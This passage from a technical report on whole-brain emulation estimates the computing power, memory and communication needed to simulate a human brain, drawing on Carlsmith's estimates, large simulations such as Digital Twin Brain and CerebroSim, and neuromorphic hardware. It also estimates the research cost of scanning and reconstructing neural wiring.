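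The networks may be much larger than the task requires, and nobody has run them on a whole retina, so Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence. They also cover functions that Moravec left out, but those functions probably don't explain the whole gap. Part of it probably comes from the difference between extracting the same information as the retina and reproducing the spikes that carry it.

Carlsmith imagines someone estimating the computing power of Nvidia's V100 chip without understanding its design, by budgeting one FLOP for each transistor at every tick of its clock. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 ticks a second, the estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, although the chip can perform only about 10^14. Understanding the design would lower the estimate by a factor of 200,000. People usually use this example to argue that counting neurons and synapses overstates the computing power needed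 to match the brain's abilities. It is much less help to an emulation project, which expects to copy the brain without understanding its design.

One biological example is the crab's stomach, where about 30 neurons generate the rhythms that move its muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of a similar circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce almost the same rhythm. A modeller who only wants the rhythm can use any version that produces it, but copying one animal would require that animal's settings, because two circuits that match under one set of conditions may differ under another. Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that most computer models cannot reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of activity.

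### How far the low estimates survive

The strongest reply is that individuality need not require extra arithmetic. People differ in their synapse strengths and wiring, but adding a strength of 0.31 takes the same arithmetic as adding one of 0.52. Once researchers have the right equations, the details that make someone an individual are mostly numbers in memory. Finding those numbers may be extremely hard and require more scanning and research compute, but it doesn't change the compute needed to run the emulation.

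This works for estimates based on counting spikes, synapses and neurons, such as Merkle's and Carlsmith's, but not for estimates based on replacing brain tissue with an engineer's program, such as Moravec's and Drexler's. A program such as an edge detector has nowhere to store a particular person's memories.

Even for the counting estimates, the reply depends on the same equations being good enough for both purposes. A generic model can lose one person's peculiarities and still perform every task. Kurzweil's upper limit for reproducing a personality was high because he allowed 1,000 calculations per synaptic event to capture complicated interactions between inputs in a neuron's branches. If he was right, copying a person would take 10^19 calculations a second for reasons unrelated to the size of the brain.

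The brain's tolerance of noise supports the low estimates. In one large simulation, Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered a single spike among millions, and the pattern of firing across the network changed completely within half a second. Real brains tolerate such disturbances, so an emulation is very unlikely to need every spike at the right moment. Carlsmith guesses that getting the firing rate right is enough in many parts of the brain, though not all.

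Experiments on single neurons give mixed support to simple models. In one test that Carlsmith lists, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 82 per cent of the spikes in one type of cell and 60 per cent in another. Some of the missed spikes are probably unpredictable, because a neuron does not always respond identically to the same input. But the experimenters worked on cells in a dish and injected current into the cell body, which bypasses the branches.

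A model can also score well but miss the spikes that matter, just as someone might predict the volume and rhythm of a conversation quite accurately without getting any of the words right. It is hard to tell whether a model has done this, because nobody knows what most neurons contribute to behaviour.

### Findings that would raise the figure

The spike-driven example leaves out or simplifies several things that could matter for a copy. The table adds them to the 20-petaflop total one at a time, using rough assumptions about the size of each.

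| Finding | Resulting total (FLOP/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Learning doubles the cost of the whole model | 4 × 10^16 | 2 times |
| Each synapse needs 30 times as much computing | 3.1 × 10^17 | 15 times |
| Synapses must be updated every millisecond | 10^19 | 500 times |
| Each neuron has 10 separately calculated branches | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6 times |
| Each neuron has 100 such branches | 10^18 | 50 times |
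| One gap junction for every 1,000 synapses, updated every millisecond | 3 × 10^16 | 1.5 times |
| The same gap junctions, updated every 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6 times |
| 100 neuromodulators spreading through the brain | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.7 times |

Learning rules could add little to the computing power an emulation needs, or more than any other factor. In the simplest rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the firing of the two neurons it joins. These rules take about 3 to 5 FLOP per update, which might fit within the 10 FLOP already allowed. Methods like those used to train artificial neural networks roughly double the computation needed to run a network.

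Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a more elaborate model of the synapse in 2016. It has several linked quantities that change at different speeds, so new experiences can leave a trace without wiping out old memories. That seems especially relevant to a copy of a person, who must keep learning and still remember childhood. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that simulating this synapse takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as simulating one with a single quantity.

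Slow learning processes need not add much to the computing power required. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the spines on neurons appear or disappear over two weeks, so a program could use many operations to compute each change without noticeably raising the total. A process that runs all the time and responds within milliseconds would add far more, because the program could no longer skip the gaps between spikes.

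Dendrites add little computation under one method of counting and a lot under another. Carlsmith considers a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and one further operation takes 10, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each process 100 inputs before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. But this small increase assumes that the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step. In a spike-driven model, only one input arrives each millisecond on average, so the ten branches require far more computation than the synapses. The reduction from ignoring silent synapses is lost if the program must constantly recalculate the branches they sit on.

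The table's figures for branches allow 10 FLOP for each branch every 0.1 milliseconds. A program might avoid some of this computation by updating a branch only when it is active. But in recordings from rats, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did, so branches may rarely be inactive.

**Gap junctions** are channels that let electric current flow between cells in both directions without waiting for a spike, so a program has to update them at every time step. They are much rarer than ordinary synapses, but with millisecond steps, even one gap junction per thousand synapses would take as much computing as all the spike-driven synapses. Some experts think modellers can treat gap junctions very simply, and neuroscientists generally consider their role minor.

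**Neuromodulators** mostly act slowly and on many cells at once. By one estimate, a terminal releases one packet of a neuropeptide (a larger signalling molecule) for about every 400 times its neuron fires. The table's figure is for tracking 100 chemicals in each of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10-micrometre cubes, with each concentration updated ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update. If the concentrations needed a thousand updates a second, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The total could be lower than the table's figure if a few averages for each brain region were enough.

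These findings would probably come together. Carlsmith points out that a brain with complicated processes in its synapses is more likely to have them in its dendrites too. The possible reductions in computing may also come together. He notes that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying patterns, so a model might represent the patterns and drop most of the cells. This could bring the requirement well below a petaflop if the goal is only to reproduce the brain's abilities. It would be safe for copying a particular person only if the differences between those neurons contributed nothing to who that person is, which nobody has shown.

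A petaflop looks like a reasonable guess for matching a brain's abilities but an optimistic one for running an emulation, because even the simple spike-driven model needs about 20 petaflops under ordinary assumptions. An exaflop machine would have about 50 times the computing power that model needs. That is enough to add several of the smaller complications or 100 branches on every neuron, but not to run synapses that must be updated every millisecond.

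## What have the largest brain simulations needed in practice?

Several teams have simulated networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain. None of the simulations whose speed is known ran at close to the speed of a living brain, although one used a machine rated at 126 petaflops, about six times what a spike-driven model needs in theory.

The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a model running in real time has a factor of 1.

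### Runs before 2023

In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, the round numbers that Sandberg and Bostrom later used for the human brain. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 ordinary processors. The cluster could not hold 10^15 synapses in memory, so the program generated each neuron's connections from a rule whenever it needed them and then discarded them. Sandberg and Bostrom thought this made the model ill-suited to emulation.

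A year later Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a much smaller but more detailed model, with six Hodgkin–Huxley compartments in each neuron and three changing quantities in each synapse. Most later teams went back to point neurons and used bigger machines. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the figures below for the cat cortex, the K computer and the GPU cluster.

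| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | Point neurons | 27 processors | 4.3 million | Generated by rule |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments | IBM Blue Gene/L | 5,942 | Generated by rule |
| IBM cat cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point neurons | 147,456 processors | 643 per spike a second | Cat anatomy, averaged |
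| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Very simple point neurons | 1.6 million processor cores | 1,542 | Based on a map of monkey brain regions |
| K computer, 2014 | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point neurons | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 | Random |
| K computer, 2019 | 6.0 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point neurons | 63,504 nodes | 322 | Random, depending on distance |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | Brain scans, averaged |

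The cat model's slowdown depended on how often its neurons fired. At their average rate of 19.1 spikes a second, the model ran about 12,000 times slower than real time.

Neuron counts make these runs look closer to a human brain than they were. IBM's network on Sequoia had six times as many neurons as a person, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with somewhere between 1,000 and 12,000 in the human brain. Another team used the K computer to simulate 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum, running 416 times slower than real time. The cerebellum holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but most of them receive very few connections, so simulating it takes much less computing power than its neuron count suggests.

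### Human-scale networks since 2023

In the Digital Twin Brain project at Fudan University in Shanghai, Lu and colleagues divided brain scans into small cubes and assigned neurons to each according to its amount of grey matter. They used a scan of the brain's fibre tracts to set the probability of connections between neurons in different cubes. The simulated neurons spike according to a simple integrate-and-fire rule, updated every millisecond, and have four types of synapse. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30.

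More than quadrupling the number of spikes less than doubled the computing time. Extending a straight line through the slowest and fastest cases suggests that about 49 seconds of computing would remain even if no neurons fired. This counts against the low estimates of running compute, which depend on the brain's neurons firing rarely. Infrequent firing saves less time in practice than in theory, because the program still has to update every neuron and synchronise thousands of processors at each step.

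Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe the largest human-scale run in *CerebroSim*. They simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. They derived the wiring from scans and filled each cube of cortex with copies of a standard circuit whose connection strengths and delays were drawn at random. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not say how many seconds of brain activity it simulated, so the slowdown relative to real time is unknown.

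The arithmetic ran at a reported average of 24.44 petaflops, which is 1.1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical peak of about 2,220 petaflops. The achieved speed is slightly above the 20 petaflops of the spike-driven estimate, but that doesn't establish that LineShine can run such a model at living speed. Real programs also do arithmetic that the estimate leaves out, and we can't check how fast the model ran without knowing how much brain time was simulated.

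In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, connected at random, on 1,024 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. They also estimated that a network with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cortex would fit on Germany's JUPITER. Some reports, including Futurism's *Computer Brain*, mistakenly said that a network of that size had already run on JUPITER.

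To estimate the requirements of larger simulations, Golosio and colleagues had four GPUs each build their share of a huge network without building the rest. This is a sensible way to estimate memory use per GPU and construction time, but it can't measure simulation speed, because no spikes travel through the missing parts. The same group ran a model of the monkey visual cortex with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses on 32 GPUs, and it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

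### A detailed mouse cortex

Most of these networks use point neurons. The largest recent simulation with more realistic cells was of the mouse cortex, which a team from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle ran on Fugaku in 2025. It had 26 billion synapses and about 9 million biophysical neurons, meaning that the model calculates currents and voltages within each cell. The team took the cell properties and the connections among 86 brain regions from the Allen Institute's databases, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*.

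Feng and colleagues report that their mouse simulation used 145,728 nodes, most of Fugaku, and achieved an estimated 7.31 petaflops, or 1.7 per cent of Fugaku's Linpack score. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the mouse model. Simulating it at the same pace and level of detail would need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s of achieved performance. At the same ratio to Linpack, that would require a machine with a Linpack score of about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the mouse model ran slower than real time, simulating a human brain in real time would need more. The theoretical estimate for a full compartment model was 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

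### How much machine each synapse takes

A run's rated speed and slowdown factor give a rough idea of the machine that would be needed at living speed:

rated FLOP/s per synapse = rated speed × slowdown factor / number of synapses

For Digital Twin Brain at its lowest firing rate, this is

126 × 10^15 × 65 / (47.8 × 10^12) = 1.7 × 10^5

The calculation assumes that the program would run proportionally faster on a faster machine. The table shows the results for six runs, scaled to the low and high counts of human synapses. The figure for 2005 assumes that each of Izhikevich's processors could do 6 billion operations a second.

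| Run | Rated FLOP/s per synapse at living speed | Human brain, 10^14 synapses | Human brain, 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 700 | 7 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 6.2 million | 6 × 10^20 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Sequoia, 2012 | 230,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |
| K computer, 2014 | 2.4 million | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 |
| K computer, 2019 | 110,000 | 1 × 10^19 | 1 × 10^20 |
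| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 170,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^20 |

Three of the runs imply similar computing requirements, even though they used different machines, programs and firing rates. Based on these runs, simulating a human brain with simple neurons would need a machine rated at 10 to 20 exaflops for 10^14 synapses, or 100 to 200 exaflops for 10^15. LineShine is rated at 2.2 exaflops.

The theoretical figure for a spike-driven model with 10^14 synapses was 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Digital Twin Brain implies 1,500 times as much. If brain models use about 1 per cent of a machine's rated speed, that accounts for a factor of 100. The rest probably comes from higher firing rates, more complicated synapses and work not included in the formula, such as sorting spikes and looking up their destinations.

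Software makes a large difference to the computing power a simulation needs. The later of the two K computer runs, five years after the first, needed 1/22 as much rated speed per synapse on the same hardware. Part of the gain came from the later model, whose neurons connected mostly to nearby ones, so their spikes had less far to travel.

Izhikevich's run used by far the least computing per synapse, even though it was the earliest. Its 27 processors had to exchange few spikes, and the program regenerated its synapses instead of fetching them. Speeding it up 4.3 million times by adding processors would require much more communication, so the figure of 0.7 exaflops is much too low for a real machine. It does suggest that the later teams used most of their computing power to move data.

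### Holding the wiring in memory

Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8,000 terabytes for a spiking model, or 8 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses. Those 8 bytes have to record which neuron the synapse leads to, how strong the synapse is and how long a spike takes to reach that neuron.

Digital Twin Brain's GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than 5 bytes for each synapse in the model. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the source, type and strength of every connection, but that much memory leaves little room for full tables, at least on the GPUs themselves. Golosio and colleagues say that the project's program does not store information about individual synapses. They do store each synapse separately in their own work, and their test on Leonardo had about 25 bytes of GPU memory available for each one. At that rate, 10^15 synapses would need 25,000 terabytes.

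Feng and colleagues cut most of the memory use by reviving Izhikevich's method of regenerating synapses instead of storing them. Their program keeps a seed for a random-number generator and uses it to reproduce a neuron's targets, strengths and delays each time the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, a more compact index reduced memory use to 65 per cent of the usual amount, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 22 per cent.

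An emulation could not use this method. A seed can reproduce a network that a random-number generator created, but no known seed generates the wiring of a particular person's brain. The method also requires the synapses to stay the same throughout the run, so the model cannot learn. An emulation would have to store every measured connection and update the stored value whenever the connection's strength changed. The largest run so far avoided this storage and updating, which would be one of the main computing demands of an emulation.

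LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes of memory, enough to store 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each. But only about 1,450 terabytes is fast memory beside the processors, so most of the synapses would have to be stored in slower memory.

### Fetching it in time

Simulating a synapse takes very little arithmetic. When a spike arrives, the processor fetches a few bytes and does an addition or two. The next synapse may be anywhere in memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

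LineShine's fast memory can deliver at most about 1.8 × 10^17 bytes a second, with all of it working at once. Even if all 8,000 terabytes of synapses fitted in that memory, a program that updated them every millisecond would have to read 8 × 10^18 bytes a second, 44 times the maximum. If it read each synapse only when a spike arrived, once a second on average, it would need about 4 per cent of the maximum. However, memory delivers data at its full rate only when a program reads long stretches in order, and processing spikes requires reading from scattered locations.

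In Digital Twin Brain's measurements, each GPU ran far below its rated speed of about 9 trillion operations a second. It reached 2 to 5 billion operations a second in the step that adds up incoming spikes, well under a thousandth of the rated speed. Even the fastest step ran at only 150 billion.

Other data-heavy programs have the same difficulty, as the HPCG test shows. It solves a set of equations in which each unknown depends on only a few others, so the machine does little arithmetic for each number it fetches. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), El Capitan reached 17.4 petaflops on this test in November 2025, just under 1 per cent of its 1,809 on Linpack. Aurora reached about half of 1 per cent of its Linpack score. Fugaku had the highest share of the large machines, at 3.6 per cent, so it nearly matches El Capitan on HPCG with a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack score.

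Brain simulations run at about the same small fraction of a machine's speed as the HPCG benchmark. The LineShine run reached 1.1 per cent of the machine's peak, and the mouse cortex simulation reached 1.7 per cent of Fugaku's Linpack score. The hardware is not the cause, since a chemistry program reached 58.9 per cent of peak on 20,480 LineShine nodes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026). At these rates, an exaflop machine delivers roughly 10 to 20 petaflops on brain simulations.

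AI chips widen the gap further, because their makers have raised arithmetic speed much faster than memory speed. Going by their 16-bit rated speed, about 17,000 Nvidia H100s could run a version of Digital Twin Brain with 10^14 synapses in real time. An H100 is rated at about 110 times the speed of one of the project's GPUs, but its memory delivers only 3.35 times as many bytes a second. If memory speed is the limit, the same model would need about 570,000 H100s, or half of Colossus 2. That figure also assumes that spikes could travel among the chips without delay.

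### Sending spikes between processors

A neuron usually sends signals to neurons simulated on many different processors. The LineShine run used about 295,000 processes (copies of the program running in parallel), and each sent messages to an average of 19,000 others. The messages averaged 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sending the messages one at a time would have used only about 4 per cent of the network's capacity.

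Feng and colleagues dealt with this by bundling messages going in roughly the same direction and passing them on through other nodes. They also took advantage of the time spikes take to travel along an axon. This delay averaged 76 time steps, so the program could send a spike before it was due and keep calculating while the message was in transit. Together these methods made the whole program 59 to 262 per cent faster.

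The time a spike takes to travel between neurons also limits how long processors can work independently. They have to exchange spikes before a spike from one processor could affect a neuron on another. If the shortest delay in the model is a tenth of a millisecond, a simulation running in real time needs 10,000 exchanges a second across the whole machine, and faster arithmetic does not reduce that number.

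Adding processors may even slow a simulation down. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on AI chips made by Graphcore. The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, a record, but only 15.6 times faster on eight. On LineShine, a model of half a brain also gained less from the last doubling of nodes, because each node had too little calculation left to keep it busy while data moved between nodes. A project whose simulation runs 65 times slower than real time therefore cannot count on reaching real time by using 65 times as many processors.

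### Traversed edges per second

Because communication matters so much, AI Impacts suggested using it to measure both brains and computers. The Graph500 ranking tests how fast a computer can follow links between points in a large network, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A spike crossing a synapse is similar to following one of these links. AI Impacts estimated the brain's performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS by multiplying 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second.

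By this measure, computers can handle the brain's traffic. Sequoia's score of 2.3 × 10^13 was already within the range. In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100s took first place in the ranking with 4.1 × 10^14, which is near the top of the range.

But the ranking overstates how fast these machines can simulate a brain. The K computer scored about 3.9 × 10^13 TEPS. Its 2019 brain simulation had 24.5 trillion synapses, each carrying 4 spikes per simulated second, and ran 322 times slower than real time. It therefore delivered about 3 × 10^11 spikes a second, less than a hundredth of the score. The search used for the ranking only has to record which points it has reached, while a brain model must also look up the strength and delay of each connection, add the result to the right neuron at the right moment, and pause for every exchange of data.

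Digital Twin Brain made 5 × 10^12 spike deliveries a second at its lowest firing rate and 1.2 × 10^13 at its highest. The higher figure is slightly below AI Impacts' lowest estimate for a living brain, which assumes that each neuron fires once every ten seconds. The machine would be about 50 times too slow to match estimates near the top of AI Impacts' range.

### Chips designed like brains

Neuromorphic computers are designed to avoid waiting for data by putting memory next to each small processor and using circuits that carry spikes directly. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Intel says it supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses while using at most 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey followed in 2025 with more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses.

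Hala Point and Darwin Monkey have many neurons but room for few synapses per neuron, about 110 and 50 respectively. Holding 10^14 synapses would take nearly 800 Hala Points, drawing about 2 megawatts in total, and holding 10^15 would take nearly 8,000.

The hardware also restricts the model. Schöfmann and colleagues note that Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth chip limit how precisely a synapse's strength can be set, which delays are possible and how neurons can behave. BrainScaleS-2, a German system that imitates neurons with analogue circuits, allows 256 synapses per neuron circuit and about 131,000 per chip, so the square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 chips. SpiNNaker, a British machine built from many simple processors, was designed for steps of one millisecond. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it first ran the same circuit 20 times slower than real time, and it reached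 real time only after its programmers reorganised the work to suit that model. Such restrictions are a serious drawback for emulation because nobody yet knows which details can be left out.

The Graphcore chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used are a compromise, since they also keep memory beside each core but run ordinary programs. Each chip delivered roughly six to fifteen times as many spikes per second as a GPU in Digital Twin Brain, though for a far smaller network. However, the chips have limited capacity. Holding 300 million synapses takes at least four of them, so holding 10^14 synapses would take more than a million.

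The energy figures are more encouraging. Delivering one spike to one synapse took 13 billionths of a joule. That comes to 1.3 megawatts at 10^14 deliveries a second and 13 megawatts at 10^15, which is less than El Capitan draws but far more than the roughly 20 watts a living brain uses. These figures cover only the chips and exclude the long-distance traffic that a whole brain would have.

### What became of the exascale predictions

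In 2009, Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM group behind the cat-sized and Sequoia runs, expected that an exaflop machine with about 4 petabytes of memory would simulate a human-scale cortex in real time, and that one would exist before 2020. Three years later, the Sequoia run made this look too optimistic. Sequoia was rated at 20 petaflops, so an exaflop machine of the same efficiency would have run the network 50 times faster, still 31 times slower than real time. Running it in real time would have taken 31 exaflops, even with model neurons simpler than most.

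IBM used the Sequoia network to test a design for its TrueNorth chip and did not claim that the network was a realistic human brain. TrueNorth appeared in 2014 with a million neurons. IBM's later chip, NorthPole, is an accelerator for machine learning.

Henry Markram made the other prominent prediction, saying in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. His Blue Brain Project had been modelling a small piece of rat cortex, including its ion channels, since 2005. Also in 2009, he called IBM's claim to have simulated a cat-sized cortex a hoax, because the simulation treated each neuron as only a point. He helped to found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013. It planned to run a cellular model of the whole human brain on an exaflop machine around the start of the 2020s.

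Many neuroscientists thought this premature. Hundreds signed an open letter against the project's direction in 2014, and after a review the project changed its leadership and put more effort into shared data and software. Lu and colleagues describe how its whole-brain simulation tools developed around The Virtual Brain, which models the average activity of populations of neurons. The project ended in 2023 without a cellular model of a human brain, two years before JUPITER, the exaflop machine at Jülich, became available.

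The project therefore stopped for reasons other than the delay in hardware. Exaflop machines have existed since 2022, but in May 2026 the Allen Institute said human brain emulation was probably still a few decades away. It expected an emulation to need something like an entire data centre, and said that even with far more computing, scientists might have to infer what some neurons do.

### Random wiring and real brains

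A network with random or averaged wiring is a fair test of whether a machine can handle the computing involved in a brain simulation. If the model has about the right number of synapses, spikes and long-distance connections, the processors do much the same work as they would for a real brain. The pattern of connections does affect speed somewhat. Lu and colleagues found that an artificial network whose cubes each connected to only two neighbours ran much faster than one based on brain scans. Golosio and colleagues expect that realistic wiring could run faster than their fully random network, because most cortical connections are short and a good program could keep them on one processor.

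Tests of whether these networks behave like a brain have so far been weak. Lu and colleagues adjusted their model until its activity resembled a person's brain scans during a visual task, and report a correlation above 0.65. But they had fitted the model to the same kind of signal, and each cube in the scan covers 27 cubic millimetres, which in the cortex contains more than 800,000 neurons, so a great many different networks could produce the same averages. Feng and colleagues show that their network can fire in a steady pattern or an irregular one resembling epilepsy, but they admit that its output does not yet match brain-scan signals. They left out learning because too little is known to set its rules across the whole brain.

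When the plans for JUPITER were announced, Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain but cannot simulate the brain itself, as Antena 3's *Oamenii de știință se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman pe supercomputerul european* reported. Markus Diesmann, who leads the work at Jülich, thinks the large networks are worth running anyway because they can do things that small ones cannot. He may be right, but that would be a discovery about large networks in general, whereas a copy of someone's brain needs that person's connections.

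The models that come closest to using a brain's real wiring are far smaller than the largest brain simulations. Researchers have mapped the connections among the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on such maps reproduce known activity in some of the fly's circuits.

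## Why might the research need more computing than the finished emulation?

Researchers must find out which details an emulation needs, whether of a fly or a person, and that takes computing the finished emulation won't need. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a model built on the fly's wiring that responds to sugar much as a living fly's brain does. To get that result, the model's builders silenced most of the simulated brain so that it would not interfere with feeding, and the virtual fly cannot fly, learn or sing. Nobody knows which missing details would let it do everything a fly does.

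### The argument in steps

An efficient emulation needs less computing because it leaves out details that do not affect the brain's behaviour, but nobody knows in advance which details those are. To find out, researchers have to run models with and without a given detail and compare the results. The more detailed models take more computing than the efficient emulation will. They also have to run many times, because there are many details to test, and leaving one out may be harmless only if another is kept. The research could therefore use more computing than the finished emulation does in years of running.

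*Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021) offers a useful comparison with transistors, though its subject is brain-like AI. A detailed model of a transistor is enormously complicated, but only a tiny part of that complexity contributes to useful computation. An engineer who knows this can treat the transistor as a switch. Someone who had never seen a computer would first have to study the transistor closely to learn that modeling it as a switch was enough.

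Sandberg and Bostrom propose an experiment that would serve this purpose for the brain. Researchers would start with a "gold standard" model of the highest possible resolution and simplify it step by step. The simplified model might need little computing power, but unless researchers had living tissue to compare it with, they could not trust it without having run the detailed model, which would need a lot.

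The computing needed for the research is a total number of operations, while the computing needed to run the emulation is a number of operations per second, so comparing them requires choosing how long the emulation runs. The research could take far more operations than a year of running the emulation and still not need a faster machine, because the operations could be spread over a longer time.

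### Who makes the argument

Most writers give only part of the argument that the research might need more computing than the finished emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom provide most of the premises. They expect that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, and that researchers will have to work at several levels of detail at once unless they find the right level early. They also note that interpreting a scan takes significant computing. But they do not add up how much computing all this would require.

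In Open Philanthropy's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create". He does not estimate how much computing it would take to create that software. Andregg says that people often overlook model building when they discuss emulation. Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that tests of what a model can do should guide the choice of which details to keep.

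A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, comes closest to quantifying the full argument. It separately estimates the computing needed to interpret a human scan, learn how neurons change over time, and run the resulting emulation. It does not count the computing for test variants or failed attempts. The estimates are rough, and the AI model Claude wrote the appendices that contain them. The essay's main conclusion is that emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to help people manage the arrival of advanced AI.

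### A hypothetical example

Suppose that researchers test 1,000 variants of a human brain model. Each variant runs for 10^5 seconds of brain time, a little over a day, and needs 10^18 FLOP/s at living speed. The tests take

1,000 × 10^5 × 10^18 = 10^26 FLOP

An exaflop machine would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years. Suppose the tests show that a model needing only 10^16 FLOP/s is enough. Running it for a year takes

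10^16 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The research has then used as much computing as the finished emulation would use in about 320 years.

In this invented example, most of the difference arises because the test models need a hundred times as much computing per second as the finished one. If they also needed only 10^16 FLOP/s, all the tests together would use as much computing as running the finished emulation for just over three years. So someone who expects the first working model to need little more computing than the most efficient one has little reason to expect the research to need a large amount.

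The comparison also assumes a single emulation. If people ran 320 copies, running them would overtake the research within a year.

The tests would take three years only if the machine ran at its full rated speed. Large brain simulations have reached only 1 to 2 per cent of their machines' rated speed, and at that rate the tests would take an exaflop machine 160 to 320 years. The finished emulation would probably lose speed in the same way, so the ratio of computing needed for the research to computing needed to run the emulation might not change much.

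### Reconstructing the wiring

Before any of these tests, a computer has to turn the scan into a wiring diagram by deciding which neuron each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belongs to. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a human brain fills about 10^21 voxels. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a tracing method that needs relatively little computing at about 1,000 FLOP per voxel, or 10^24 FLOP in total. An older method, which starts from a point inside a neuron and works outwards, takes about 100 times as much, or 10^26 FLOP.

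At a sustained 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 chip would need about 32 years for the less demanding method and 3,200 years for the more demanding one. The essay gives 30 to 300 years, which leaves out most of this range. At $2 an hour per chip, the first method would cost roughly $560,000 and the second $56 million. Tracing suits AI chips much better than brain simulation does, because it consists largely of the operations those chips were designed for. At its theoretical peak, Colossus 2 would finish the less demanding method in about 15 minutes.

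These figures exclude aligning the images. The expansion method the essay considers would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks and swell them before imaging, so a computer would have to correct the distortions and fit the blocks back together. The essay gives no estimate for this step but assumes it costs less than tracing. Even after hundredfold compression, storing the images for a year at ordinary cloud prices would cost about $2.4 billion, thousands of times as much as the cheap tracing.

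The total cost of a wiring diagram is far higher, but most of the money goes to microscopes and people. For a mouse, Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion. Proofreaders correct the places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. That takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take more than 40 hours for a mouse neuron. Schons expects automation to remove nearly all of this work within a few years, and the table gives costs before and after that change. The fly's cost before automation is $100 for each of its 140,000 neurons.

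| Brain | Cost with human proofreading | First brain with automated proofreading | Each later brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About $14 million | Already mapped | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Mouse | $7 billion to $21 billion | Low hundreds of millions | Tens of millions |
| Human | No estimate | About $100 billion | Tens of billions |

The human figures are the mouse figures multiplied by about a thousand. Later brains cost less because the project has already bought its microscopes. The essay's estimate for a human scan is much lower, at about $4 billion, because it assumes that engineers can combine expansion with microscopes faster than today's.

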